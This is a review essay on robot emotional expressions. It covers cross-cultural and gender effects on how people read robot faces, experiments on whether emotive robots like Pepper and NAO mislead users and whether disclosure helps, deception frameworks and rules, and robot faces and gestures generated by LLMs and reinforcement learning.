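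The researchers also tested the theory about eyes and mouths by moving only part of the robot's face. Westerners did better than East Asians when only the mouth moved, as the theory predicts. But East Asians did no better than Westerners when only the eyes and eyebrows moved.

In the final experiment, 15 East Asians and 15 Westerners saw the robot's expressions along with videos that provided context. The context seemed to override the cultural differences, most notably for fear. Bennett and Šabanović suggest that designers who can create the right context may be able to build robots whose expressions work across cultures.

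The failure to find other cultural differences is weak evidence that there are none. The experiment that compared all three groups had only 16 people in each, and the researchers calculated that its statistical power for culture was 0.32. If the true difference were as large as the one they observed, an experiment of that size would produce a significant result only about one time in three.

The two robots' results may also be compatible because the tests differed. MiRAE showed basic emotions on a moving face, while viewers saw KOBIAN-R only in photographs, and most of its expressions were subtler. Trovato suggests that culture matters more as expressions become more complex.

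Trovato's work supports the point about context. Among 42 people, 45% recognised fear in KOBIAN-R's frightened face when they saw it alone, and 52% thought it was sad. When the sentence "Oh no! It's too dangerous" accompanied the face, 83% recognised fear. But when a sentence contradicted an already recognisable expression, people mostly went by the face. Words can therefore clarify a vague expression, but they may do little to correct a clear but misleading one.

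*Geometric Simplification in Humanoid Robot Facial Design* (Tawaki, Kanaya and Yamamoto, 2026) uses an even simpler kind of face, with two eyes and a mouth made by tilting, bending or flattening circles. Combining 19 versions of the eyes with 7 of the mouth gives 133 possible faces. Participants assigned emotions to the faces and could leave a face unlabelled if no emotion fitted. In the researchers' earlier survey, Danish and Japanese university students largely agreed about happy, angry, sad and neutral faces but differed significantly over disgust, fear and surprise.

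The 2026 study added groups of Japanese university and junior high school students. Their answers overlapped a great deal with those of the earlier Japanese group, and none of the three groups agreed on a face for fear. This suggests that the method gives consistent results among young Japanese people. The paper gives neither sample sizes nor test statistics. The new survey had no Danish participants, so it adds nothing to the comparison with Denmark. That comparison needs repeating because an earlier analysis of such simplified faces found no significant differences between the two countries.

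Fear was the only emotion over which Bennett and Šabanović's groups differed, and the one that context helped most. It was also the hardest to recognise in the research that Stock-Homburg reviewed. This may be because viewers rely more on the situation and on what they have learned to expect when a face alone is ambiguous. If so, cultural differences should be largest for ambiguous displays, and making a display clearer might reduce them.

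### What nationality stands for

All these studies group viewers by country or region. Most research on robots and culture does the same, because nationality is easy to record and lets researchers repeat a comparison. But nationality only stands in for the habits and beliefs that might change how someone reads a face, and these can vary widely within a country.

The cultural groups can also be very rough. Trovato's description of the second survey lists six South Koreans among the 34 Western participants, perhaps by mistake. Bennett and Šabanović's East Asian group in the United States included Japanese, South Korean and Chinese students. All of them had chosen to study in America and passed an English test, so they may have been more used to American expressions than most people in their home countries.

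Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021) measured people's values as well as their nationality, and had them play a ball-throwing game with two on-screen players, one representing a human and the other the robot iCub. People with more collectivist values threw the ball to the robot more often, while nationality did not predict how they played. The game measured willingness to include a robot rather than how people read its face, but measuring more than nationality could also improve studies of emotional displays. For KOBIAN-R's symbols, it probably matters more whether viewers read Japanese comics than whether they are Japanese.

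How researchers measure attitudes can also affect the differences they find. Diana and colleagues (2022) found that in a questionnaire, Japanese participants expressed more positive attitudes to robots than Dutch participants, but an indirect test showed no such difference. People may draw on ideas about their own culture when a question invites them to. Studies of robots' faces mostly rely on direct questions too.

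### The viewer's gender and the robot's

Men and women might read robots' displays differently. Women score higher than men on average in tests of perceiving and understanding human emotions, so they might be expected to read robots better too. Viewers might also judge the same behaviour differently depending on whether the robot seems male or female.

Chita-Tegmark, Lohani and Scheutz (2019) examined both possibilities in *Gender Effects in Perceptions of Robots and Humans with Varying Emotional Intelligence*. In their first experiment, 197 people each watched a video in which a supervisor reprimands an employee and leaves, and a colleague then responds. The colleague was either a person or PR2, a large robot with a head and two arms. In the supportive version, PR2 turned towards the employee, opened its arms and offered to help. In the cold version, it turned away, crossed its arms and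 told the employee to do better. The robot was called either Peter or Katie and had a matching synthetic voice. Viewers rated the colleague's emotional intelligence with 24 statements, such as "Understands people's emotions".

The colleague's behaviour had by far the largest effect. Viewers rated supportive colleagues much higher than cold ones, and it made no difference whether the colleague was a robot or a person. They also rated the male versions higher than the female ones. On a standard scale of effect size from 0 to 1, the effect was 0.44 for behaviour and 0.04 for the colleague's gender.

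To check whether the voice had caused the gender difference, the researchers gave another 197 people the story as text, with photographs of the two colleagues. The male versions again received higher ratings. In a third experiment, 100 people read a version without names or photographs and ranked possible names for the colleague. They thought male names more likely for a cold colleague and female names more likely for a supportive one.

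Chita-Tegmark and colleagues conclude that people expect more emotional intelligence from women, so a supportive Peter exceeds expectations while a cold Katie falls short of them. This is plausible, but the third experiment shows only that people hold the stereotype, not that it caused the ratings in the first two. The characters in each story were also either all male or all female, so Katie was responding to a woman whom another woman had just reprimanded. Viewers may have judged the whole scene differently, and the experiments cannot separate that effect from the effect of the robot's apparent gender.

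Participants' own gender had no overall effect in any of the three experiments. In the text version, men rated the human colleague higher than the robot, while women rated the robot higher. Women also rated cold female colleagues lower than cold male ones. Neither pattern appeared in the videos, so both findings need to be replicated before designers rely on them.

In *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*, Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) showed 329 people a picture of a masculine or a feminine robot. Some also read that it was gentle and aware of feelings, others that it was independent and decisive, and the rest read no description. The masculine robot seemed more suitable for tasks such as repairing a bike or guarding a home, but appearance made no difference for stereotypically feminine tasks such as looking after a child or providing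 therapy. People found the robot more human-like when its appearance and described personality fit the same gender stereotype, for example when a feminine robot was described as gentle.

That last result could matter for honesty if a robot that seems more human-like also seems more likely to have feelings, but the study did not test this. Neither study varied a robot's apparent gender and had viewers name the emotion on its face, so they don't show whether people would see the same frown as anger on a masculine robot and sadness on a feminine one. There is much less evidence that gender changes what a robot's emotional display means than that culture does, and the evidence on gender mostly concerns how people evaluate the robot's character.

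### Fitting a display to its audience

A company that has tested a robot only in Italy has little reason to assume that people in Egypt will read its expressions correctly, even if those expressions accurately match the robot's state. Sharkey and Sharkey judge developers' responsibility by what the developers could have foreseen, and published results like Trovato's make it harder for developers to call such misreadings unforeseeable.

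One remedy is to give each audience its own version of the display. Like printing a warning in two languages, this need not be dishonest. The same state inside the robot would cause every version, and each audience would see a form it understood.

But designers may have other reasons for adapting a robot. Trovato also staged video calls with two robots, one that greeted people in Japanese and one in Arabic, using recordings of a single robot in different colours. Egyptian participants preferred the Arabic-speaking version and showed signs of discomfort with the Japanese one. That gives a company a reason to make its robots seem local, even if people don't understand them any better. Berzuk and colleagues describe a robot that used a culturally adapted script to get more help from people, which served the robot's task but not necessarily the people helping it.

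Adapting to individual users also requires the robot to guess which group they belong to, perhaps from their name, accent or appearance. Even a correct guess may not help. In Trovato's survey, knowing that viewers were Japanese barely helped predict which version of a face they would prefer, though it did predict that they would like the symbols. Mistakes would mainly affect people who don't fit the pattern for their group, such as someone with a Japanese name who grew up in Peru. A robot with one face also can't show different expressions to an Egyptian and an Italian it is talking to at the same time.

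Adapting a robot's gender raises a similar problem. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues suggest a female voice for robots that show emotional intelligence, because a male voice may impress people at first and disappoint them later. They suggest a male voice might be better in delicate situations, where people may react less badly to the robot's mistakes. Either choice could change how people judge the robot without changing how well it understands them. Either would also use a gender stereotype and repeat it to everyone who met the robot.

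CARESSES, a European and Japanese project on robots for older people, tried to reduce the risk of stereotyping by having the robot start with experts' assumptions about a person's culture and revise them as it learns what the person likes. This should work better for choosing a topic of conversation than for showing alarm, because a robot may get only one chance to warn someone that its grip is failing. Adding plain words to the facial expression would be safer for such a warning. The robot would still need to know which language the person speaks, but it would not have to guess how someone of that nationality or gender will interpret its expression.

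## Whether people are taken in, and whether telling them helps

A robot's emotional display can deceive people only if they think the robot has the emotion. Recognition tests measure only whether people can name the emotion on the robot's face. Researchers often study the belief indirectly, by asking people how much they like the robot or whether they approve of what it did.

People may believe that a robot has feelings, respond to it as if it did, or judge its display to be wrong, but these do not always go together. The AIBO owner who could not bring herself to sell her robot dog felt protective of it, although she believed it had no feelings. Someone who wrongly believed that the dog could suffer might have sold it anyway. A parent who has never been fooled by a toy can still disapprove of one made to act as if it loves children.

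Some research on chatbots measures belief and response separately. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants answered questions about belief, such as whether AI assistants feel upset when someone insults them. They also learned that the servers were about to shut down, and could respond by saying goodbye to their AI or leave at once. People can say goodbye without believing that anyone is listening. The answers about belief are also hard to interpret, because they correlated only weakly (0.28 to 0.30) with answers about whether AI is conscious. Some people who say that a machine "feels" may not mean that it consciously experiences anything.

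A person's response to a machine can do harm whatever they believe about the machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks, describes users who treated a chatbot as though it had emotions and needs they had to attend to, and who sometimes put those needs before their own.

### Four weeks with Pepper

Van Maris and colleagues took a Pepper robot to two retirement villages whose residents live independently. Seventeen people signed up, but the researchers excluded two who scored low on a test of cognitive function, and one more could not finish. That left nine men and five women aged 61 to 90. Twice a week for four weeks, each of them sat opposite Pepper for five to eight minutes while it talked about the seven wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. An experimenter prompted the robot when to continue.

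The ten participants in the test group had four sessions with an emotive Pepper and four with a non-emotive one, some in one order and some in the other. The four in the control group met only the non-emotive robot. The emotive robot used the happy or sad manner from the team's polar bear study, depending on the topic. The two versions differed in voice and movement, so the non-emotive Pepper apparently also said "Sorry to hear that" when someone described a bad experience.

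Van Maris and colleagues thought that emotional deception was too subjective to measure directly, so their questionnaires asked how far people accepted Pepper, how they perceived it and how attached they were to it, but not whether it had feelings. If people rated the emotive version as more intelligent, for example, or as more of a social being, its displays might have deceived them. But the test group's ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly on any scale. Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not change significantly over the four weeks.

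This does not rule out that Pepper deceived some participants. With only ten people meeting both versions, even an efficient analysis would detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) only about three times in ten. The comparison could also measure only what the emotive behaviour added. Both versions had a face, a voice and some sympathetic lines, so participants could have believed that both had feelings and rated them the same. The scales are also a poor measure of belief. A participant could be sure that Pepper was sad about the lost Statue of Zeus without finding it any more intelligent, or could enjoy the livelier robot without believing anything false.

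A few results suggest that the emotive robot did have an effect. The test group rated Pepper's social presence higher than the control group did (p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold) and agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper" (p = 0.04). The two people who became highly attached were both in the test group and stayed attached throughout. Van Maris and colleagues take the difference in social presence as a sign that some deception may have occurred.

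That evidence is weak as well. The control group had only four people, who may already have been less interested in robots, and the test group did not rate Pepper significantly higher after the emotive sessions than after the others. The researchers compared the groups on 13 scales and nine statements about attachment. Even if the emotive behaviour had no effect, about one of those 22 comparisons would probably have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Besides, people can have feelings for a robot without believing that it has any for them.

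In the final interviews, the researchers came closest to asking whether participants believed Pepper had feelings. They explained that a robot deceives its user when it displays emotions, which may give the user a wrong idea of its abilities, and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three of the 14 said yes, including the two who were highly attached. All three found this acceptable because the robot would otherwise have seemed too much like a machine. The others mostly answered that Pepper was a machine or a tool, and one called it "a distraction for when you are lonely". These answers are fairly good evidence that most participants did not believe in Pepper's feelings, though some people may not like to admit to a researcher that a robot fooled them.

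Critics of emotional robots worry most about people unlike these participants, who were cognitively healthy and all but one of whom had a partner and said they were not lonely. The researchers also deliberately kept Pepper's displays mild, and Pepper had few occasions to seem affectionate in a talk about ancient monuments. The researchers note that in an earlier study by another team, people with mild cognitive impairment gave a robot higher ratings on nearly every scale, but that study used a different robot in a different situation.

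### Pepper's opinions about lunch

A robot can also suggest feelings through its choice of words. In *The Impact of Affective Verbal Expressions in Social Robots*, van Maris, Sutherland and colleagues (2020) had 30 adults talk with the robot Pepper about a week of lunches. With half the adults, Pepper spoke as if it had opinions and feelings. It said it was "sorry" to report that the kitchen was serving chicken, and it said "I think eating fish is good for you". With the other half, it gave the same information impersonally. The two groups did not differ significantly in their mood, their perception of the robot or their acceptance of it.

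The researchers offer two opposite interpretations. If emotional language does nothing for users, designers should keep it to a minimum, since it may raise false expectations. But if it has no effect, it also seems to do no harm. Both interpretations depend on the wording having made no difference, which an experiment with 15 people in each group is too small to establish. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they thought Pepper was really sorry about the chicken. Most participants knew a fair amount about robotics.

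### Which deceptions people condemn

People's moral judgements are easier to measure than their beliefs. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues had 498 people each read one of three stories, each matching one of Danaher's three types of deception. In one, a robot tells an elderly woman that her dead husband is still alive. In another, a robot housekeeper secretly films the guests in a rented home. In the third, a robot in a home goods shop says that it is in pain while helping to move a heavy object. A co-worker tells it to stop, and another worker has to take its place.

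Readers rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said how they would justify its behaviour and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

| | Comforting lie | Feigned pain | Secret filming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | +22.7 | −39.3 | −74.6 |
| Deceptiveness | 62.4 | 60.4 | 78.3 |
| Readers who gave one of the common justifications | 58% | 27% | 24% |
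| Readers who said someone else was also deceptive | 21% | 25% | 80% |

Readers found the comforting lie and the feigned pain about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. So people do not equate being deceptive with being wrong, which fits Sharkey and Sharkey's view that deception is wrong when it does harm. Of the 45 people who gave a common justification for the feigned pain, 44 said it could help the robot form bonds with the people around it.

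But the study doesn't show that people object to feigned pain in itself. The robot's complaint left another worker to do the lifting, and readers may have disapproved of that. Each type of deception appeared in only one story, so other details of the stories could explain the differences. More than a quarter of this story's readers also didn't clearly identify the robot's expression of pain as the behaviour they were judging.

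The robot in the story also said it was in pain, and people might judge a wordless wince less harshly. They might also react differently if they met the robot, because these readers only read about the deception rather than experiencing it.

Rosero and colleagues expected more readers to be unsure whether feigned pain was deceptive, since philosophers disagree about it, but readers were no more unsure about this story than about the others. Most readers saw the robot as the only deceiver. Even among those who mentioned the robot's programming, 62% did not call anyone else deceptive. In the filming story, by contrast, most readers named the owner or manager of the property. If Sharkey and Sharkey are right that developers and sellers are partly responsible for deceptive displays, the public may often overlook their responsibility.

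### Telling children what a robot lacks

Telling people the truth about a robot may not help if its display has misled them about its feelings. It seemed not to help when Turkle and her colleagues had a developer explain Cog to children, who were soon treating it as a playmate again. Researchers have also shown children how a robot is programmed, or introduced the robot as a machine, and the children's views of it changed little.

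Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* that those explanations may have focused on the wrong facts. Children can accept that people built a robot and control it, and still think it has a mind. The researchers therefore told children what a robot lacks instead of how it works.

In their experiment, 144 children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with the robot NAO, which chatted, mimed sports for them to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she used these interruptions to explain that NAO lacked human capacities such as emotions, self-consciousness and an understanding of other people. After the story, for example, she said that robots can say only what is in their computer. The other children heard unrelated facts, such as that fairy tales often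 feature dragons. The robot said the same things to both groups, and afterwards the children rated it from 1 to 5.

| What the children rated | Heard unrelated facts | Heard what NAO lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like capacities | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Being alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Feeling of being with someone | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 |

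All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in closeness. The explanations changed the children's beliefs about NAO much more than their relationship with it. Children who had heard what NAO lacked trusted it somewhat less but felt almost as close to it as the others did. Their closeness therefore does not seem to have depended mainly on believing that NAO had a mind.

The change in belief may be smaller than it looks in the table. Some of the questions closely matched what the experimenter had just said, so children could answer by repeating her. On a nine-point scale from human to machine, the explanations moved the children's average rating of NAO only from 5.0 to 6.0. The children also heard more than one reminder a minute, which would be hard to keep up at home. The explanations covered several capacities together, so the experiment can't show the effect of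 learning only that a robot has no emotions.

Later experiments tested other ways of informing children about robots. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children met a NAO robot, and some of them could see that a person was operating it. Those children thought it was less autonomous and less human-like, but they did not feel less close to it or trust it less. In *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told some of the 276 children that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. Those children felt less close to it and trusted it less, which the analysis linked to their seeing it as less human-like.

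The fall in closeness does not necessarily contradict the first experiment, which also found slightly less closeness among the children who had heard the explanations. The later experiment had nearly twice as many children, so a small difference was easier to detect. But who gives the explanation may also matter, since a child who has been having fun with a robot might feel snubbed when it says it has no feelings. Van Straten and colleagues had deliberately avoided having the robot give the explanation, partly because a robot that describes its own nature seems to have the self-consciousness it is supposed to lack.

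### Being frank with adults

If a robot's job is to encourage people, frankness could make it less effective. In *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception*, Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021) drew on an experiment in which 92 people exercised with Pepper and could stop whenever they liked. Participants did more repetitions if the robot seemed interested in them, for instance by saying it was pleased to meet them, than if it made neutral conversation. They also did more if it claimed to share their exercise preferences.

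For a second study, the researchers wrote a franker script. In this version, Pepper mentioned that people had designed and programmed it. It suggested that the patient's therapist would be impressed with her performance, rather than claiming to be pleased itself. It also mentioned other people with similar difficulties, without claiming to share them. A group of 121 people watched videos of this version, the original version and a robot that made no social conversation.

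Winkle and colleagues conclude that human-like behaviour is important to how such robots work and poses relatively little ethical risk. They recommend adapting it to the user rather than avoiding it. A robot can sometimes encourage people without claiming a feeling, as in the line about the therapist, provided that the therapist really would be impressed.

When disclosure works, people no longer hold the false belief, so the display no longer deceives them. But the robot's smile still isn't connected to anything inside the robot, so by the functional standard it would be more accurate to call it harmless than honest.

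### Whether knowing is enough

Berzuk and colleagues doubt that informing people is enough to protect them. They compare meeting a social robot with giving informed consent to medical treatment. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realise that surgeons will take out a whole organ, and so be informed without understanding. With robots, they add, people may understand the facts and still be unable to act on them, because movement and face-like shapes trigger social instincts. They cite an experiment in which a robot pressed people to continue a menial task. Participants knew they could stop at any time, but nearly half kept obeying, and many thought the robot was broken or mistaken.

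That experiment shows that people may give in to a robot against their own judgement, but not that they thought the robot had feelings. Berzuk and colleagues write that a robot can create a false impression even in users who know its true nature, but the Amsterdam experiments suggest that people can lose much of the false belief while keeping most of the attachment. A better explanation might help people who still hold a false belief, but further explanation will do little for those who know the facts and remain attached. In their case, it becomes more important to limit how a company can exploit the attachment.

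A bar profits from selling alcohol, which weakens its customers' judgement, so the law requires it to take steps to keep them safe. Berzuk and colleagues argue that companies selling social robots should likewise be accountable for the risks they create. They also disagree with Danaher's relaxed view of superficial state deception, because people who overestimate a robot may trust it too much.

They accept that some mismatch between a social robot's appearance and its abilities is unavoidable, but suggest limiting it to matters with little relevance to the user's decision. By that test, a storytelling robot's smile at the lost dog's return is a minor problem, but a companion robot's sad face when its owner tries to cancel her subscription is a serious one, even if she knows the robot feels nothing.

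### How much a robot may claim about itself

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose that designers should justify the amount of deception a robot's purpose requires. Their draft framework has four levels, which depend on what a machine claims about itself:

- At Level 0, it does not claim to be human-like. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner is an example.
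- At Level 1, it has human-like features but makes clear that it is a machine, for example by saying "I am just a robot".
- At Level 2, it seems to have aims of its own and does not correct people who believe this. An exercise coach might say "I believe in you!"
- At Level 3, it claims to have emotions, desires or a lasting self.

Babel and colleagues think Level 1 should be the standard for most applications. They would allow Level 3 only in rare cases, such as a robot telling a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die" while human help is on its way. At every level, they want users or their guardians to give consent in advance, through a conversation that covers possible situations and risks.

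A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3, but drops to Level 1 if it adds that it was joking and cannot really love things. On this scale, a correction cancels the original claim. The experiments with children suggest that a correction can change beliefs, but give less reason to think it changes attachment. Emotional claims may also influence people who don't believe them. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which NAO tried to sway people's guesses about how many jelly beans were in a jar. It had much more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system.

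The levels are easier to apply to speech than to faces. A robot that says "I am happy" claims to have an emotion, but Sparrow and Fischer would disagree about whether a robot that smiles does. The framework also assumes that machines cannot have emotions. Kismet's fearful face might therefore count as Level 3, like a chatbot that says it loves its users, even though the face accurately reflected a state that worked somewhat like fear.

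Consent in advance is also difficult at Level 3. If the suicidal person remembers agreeing that the robot could pretend to miss her, its words may not move her. If she has forgotten, the robot is deceiving her, even though she agreed to it earlier. The same problem would arise with someone who, in the early stages of dementia, agreed to a companion robot and later came to believe it loved her.

### What the rules require

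Most existing rules focus on telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Under the British principles of robotics of 2010, which van Straten and colleagues quote in a later published form, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and their machine nature should be transparent. The principles are not law. The British standard BS 8611 of 2016, which is guidance for designers, also warns against deception and "unnecessary anthropomorphization", but Winkle and colleagues point out that it neither defines deception nor explains why it might be wrong. IEEE 7001, an international engineering association's standard, calls for autonomous systems to be transparent. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and Babel and colleagues think that it makes Level 3 legally questionable. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour,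 and Article 50 requires disclosure when people interact with AI. As adopted in 2024, the Act set the ban to start in February 2025 and the disclosure requirement in August 2026. But Article 50 makes an exception where it is already obvious that people are dealing with AI, which may often be true of a robot like Pepper. It also does not require anyone to explain that the robot has no feelings, which was part of what the children in Amsterdam heard before they changed their minds about NAO.

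## Whether reactions generated in real time are more honest

A friend who laughs a moment late, or the same way at every joke, may seem to be pretending. Some makers of robot faces promote their products as less repetitive. *做过关节模组和灵巧手的00后 想给机器人造一张你不会害怕的人脸* (童, 2026) profiles one of them, Lingyan, a new company in Hangzhou. Its founder, Zhao Changyi, says that some rival faces play one fixed movement for every laugh and another for every cry. He says Lingyan's face judges the mood of the moment and chooses between a tight-lipped smile, a grin and a hearty laugh.

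Such a face would probably seem more sincere, but whether it would be more honest depends on what determines the choice. Researchers have described this in more detail for several other robots.

### From two lines of dialogue to a smile

As far as its builders knew, the Furhat robot that smiled at a picture was the first whose emotional displays came from a large language model. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, a person and the robot sat on either side of a touchscreen and sorted pictures from least to most positive. Whenever either asked the other's opinion of a picture, the robot's software sent GPT-3.5 a short text.

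The text began with instructions that described the task as classifying emotion in a conversation between a human and a robot and listed six numbered options: happy, sad, fear, anger, surprise and neutral. The last two turns of the conversation followed. In the example, these were the person's remark about the cool-looking picture and the robot's reply. The text ended with the word "Robot", a colon and an opening bracket.

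The natural continuation of this text is a number. The researchers limited the answer to a single token (a word, part of a word or a number) and turned off randomness, so the same conversation should always produce the same answer. Here the answer would be 1, for happy, and Furhat would smile during a pause of about a second before its next sentence. The pause gave the answer time to arrive, but the answer sometimes took two to four seconds and occasionally never came. If the person and the robot had merely agreed on where to put a picture, the answer could have been 6, for neutral, however upsetting the picture was.

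If the projector behind Furhat's face had been overheating during this exchange, the text would have been the same, and so would the smile. The robot would also have smiled if the picture had shown a car crash but the two of them had used the same words about it. If both had called the picture heartbreaking, the model would probably have output 2, for sad.

A display fits the context if it changes with the situation in the way people expect. It tracks an internal state if it changes when that state changes and the situation stays the same. Kismet's face tracked a state, because the same toy could produce a pleased or displeased expression depending on the robot's drives. Furhat's smile fitted the conversation, but the software used no variable describing the robot's condition. The number 1 was briefly an internal state, but it affected only the face.

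The smile was not a report of the language model's feelings either. GPT-3.5 was instructed to label a conversation, much as a reader might guess the mood of a character in a play. Its activations, the numbers it computed internally while producing the label, may have contained more information than the label did, but Furhat's software did not read them.

Newer models can take images and sound as well as text. If Furhat's software had also sent the model the picture, the robot would have been less likely to smile at a car crash. Its expressions would have suited the situation better, but they still would not have been connected to anything about the robot itself.

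### What the matching faces changed

To test whether fit matters to people, Mishra and colleagues had each participant play three games with the robot. In one, the robot's face matched the emotion the model gave. In another, it showed a sad face for a pleasant emotion and a happy face for an unpleasant one. In the third, it showed no expression. Of the 47 participants, the researchers excluded one who was over the age limit and three who had watched only the touchscreen.

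Each game had three sets of five pictures. Players earned a point for every picture they put in the same position as a group of 21 other people had in a survey. After each game they rated 12 statements about the robot and the conversation on a nine-point scale. The paper's test statistics imply these average advantages for the matching face:

| | Over no expression | Over a mismatching face |
|---|---|---|
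| Positive impression of the conversation (1–9) | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| The robot's understanding and emotions (1–9) | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Human-likeness (1–9) | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Sorting score (0–5) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

All of these differences except the 0.3 are statistically significant. When the researchers asked people which game they had liked best, 23 chose the one with matching faces, 15 (more than a third) chose the one with no expression, 3 chose the one with mismatching faces, and 2 could not decide.

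The better sorting scores are surprising, since the model did not see the pictures or know the correct order. A sad face after a remark about a sad picture may have helped players notice or remember the remark. But the analysis treated all the scores as if they came from different people, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. For the ratings, a second analysis accounted for who gave each rating and ranked the three games in the same order. The paper reports no such check for the scores.

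The conditions also made the robot's faces easier to notice. The experimenter told players to watch the robot, the pictures faded whenever the robot discussed them, and every expression was at full strength. In an ordinary conversation, people might be less likely to notice a matching face.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 predicted the robot's emotions reliably, but they did not have people label the same conversations for comparison. They compared the model's answers with the emotions that the pictures were meant to show, and agreement ranged from 41% for anger to 65% for surprise. As they acknowledge, this is a poor test of the model, because people can talk calmly about an upsetting picture. However, it illustrates that the robot's face followed what people said rather than the pictures they were discussing.

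### Composing a face or a gesture

Furhat had one expression for each label, but Xpress, which produced 245 faces for children's stories, gives the language model much more freedom. Antony and colleagues divided the work into three steps. The model first split a story wherever the mood changed and chose colours to suit each part. It then described a face for each part in words, taking account of the earlier parts and faces, and finally turned the descriptions into code. For the first two steps, the researchers instructed it to act as a talented animator working at Disney. An animator makes a character look frightened to suit a frightening story, and viewers don't expect the drawing itself to feel fear.

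Fifteen adults each listened to three stories, during which the robot showed about 60 different faces. On average, they thought the face suited the story 72% of the time, but one listener said 20% and two others said 95%. Some mismatches were in how strong the emotion looked, as when a listener thought the robot should have looked more scared.

Eight children aged 7 to 11 also heard some of the stories and rated the faces 4.4 out of 5. One child gave a good explanation of why the face changed, saying that the robot was sometimes "not very happy because the people were always throwing trash everywhere". The child may have been describing a performance, or may have thought that the robot itself minded the trash. The face would be deceptive only if the child thought the robot minded.

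Generating faces during a conversation took too long, so Xpress generated 72 of them beforehand and chose among them as people talked. It transcribed a person's speech five words at a time. A language model, instructed to act as an "empathetic and supportive social robot", received the latest words, the current face and the time since the face had last changed. It picked an emotion and an intensity, or left the face unchanged. When the person finished speaking, a larger model wrote the robot's reply and chose a face for the first three seconds of the reply.

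Another 15 people talked with this robot about how they were feeling, and on average thought its face was appropriate 75% of the time. One complained that it showed too much emotion over a question about food, and another said it could look "sad but not empathetic". Neither study included a robot with ordinary predefined faces, so the results don't show that Xpress improves on them.

One participant said that the robot's reactions were reassuring because they showed it was "actually listening", and that they encouraged people to share more. This is partly true. Pepper's nods in the trust experiment followed a script, but Xpress could frown at the news of a late night only after its software had transcribed the words and its model had picked an unpleasant emotion. The frown therefore depended on how the software had classified what the person said. It was fairly good evidence that the robot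 had processed the words, but not that it was concerned, and it gave the speaker no information about who else might read the transcript.

Robots can generate gestures in a similar way. Chen and Bian (2026), in *Real-Time Synchronized Interaction Framework for Emotion-Aware Humanoid Robots*, describe software for the humanoid NAO that estimates the valence and arousal of a person's voice and passes them to a language model. The model writes both the robot's reply and its movements, using examples from a predefined library. If the software expects the speech to last t seconds, it makes the gesture last

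T = β × t,

where β is a number between 0.9 and 1.1 that reflects the emotional rhythm. A gesture for a four-second sentence can therefore last from 3.6 to 4.4 seconds. On average, the movements were 0.22 seconds out of step with the speech, compared with 0.64 seconds for fixed gestures. In an evaluation with 20 raters, Chen and Bian report 21% better emotional alignment than with a rule-based system.

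This software uses information about the robot's body only to limit its gestures. It starts each movement from the position in which the last one ended and rejects movements that the joints cannot make. A gesture's emotional character comes largely from the other person's voice, so sinking shoulders are better evidence that the person sounded sad than that anything is wrong with NAO.

A lasting memory could bring such displays closer to tracking a state of the robot. In 第一财经's *对话首形科技U航* (2026), Hu Yuhang, the founder of the robot-face company AheadForm, describes Character Mind, a software layer between a language model and the robot. It stores memories, keeps the character's personality consistent and, according to Hu, works with any company's language model. Suppose a robot with such a memory smiled less at someone who had insulted it the day before and was also slower to help that person.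 Two people could then say the same words and get different faces, for a reason that also explained the robot's other behaviour, which would be something like resentment in the functional sense. If the memory only helped the model work out how an offended character would look, the face would still be a performance, though a more consistent one.

### Learning from approval

A robot can learn which reactions people like instead of relying on a language model to choose a suitable one. Manaseryan and Kennington (2026), in *Making Human-Robot Interaction Emotionally Appropriate with Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, did this with the toy robot Cozmo. Their software chooses among six groups of emotions, one of which is joy and hope. They first trained it on 10,000 computer-generated dialogues in which a human asked questions and Cozmo answered like a child. It then chose the right group for about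 90% of test dialogues of the same kind, but on the real robot its displays often didn't suit the conversation.

The researchers therefore continued the training during live conversations. One tutor talked with Cozmo for about nine hours, over 18 sessions and 542 turns, and answered yes or no to the robot's displays. The training used a form of reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely if it earns more reward than the alternatives. Approval rose from 51.4% to an average of 85.4% across the sessions, and to 94.9% in the last.

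Ten new people then compared the robot before and after this training, without knowing which version was which. Six agreed that the retrained robot's emotions matched its speech, and none agreed that the earlier version's did. What Cozmo learned from one tutor therefore seems to have suited some other people too, although the sample was small.

None of this training rewarded the robot for showing its own condition. Suppose that a yes is worth 1 and a no is worth 0. The average reward for showing display e in conversation c is then

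R(e, c) = the probability that the tutor approves of e in c.

The training favours the display with the highest R. Suppose the tutor tells Cozmo good news when its battery is nearly empty, and would approve of a joyful display 90% of the time and a tired one 30% of the time. The robot will learn to look joyful whatever its charge. Giving the software the battery reading would not change this, because a robot that looked tired when its charge was low would earn less approval than one that ignored the reading.

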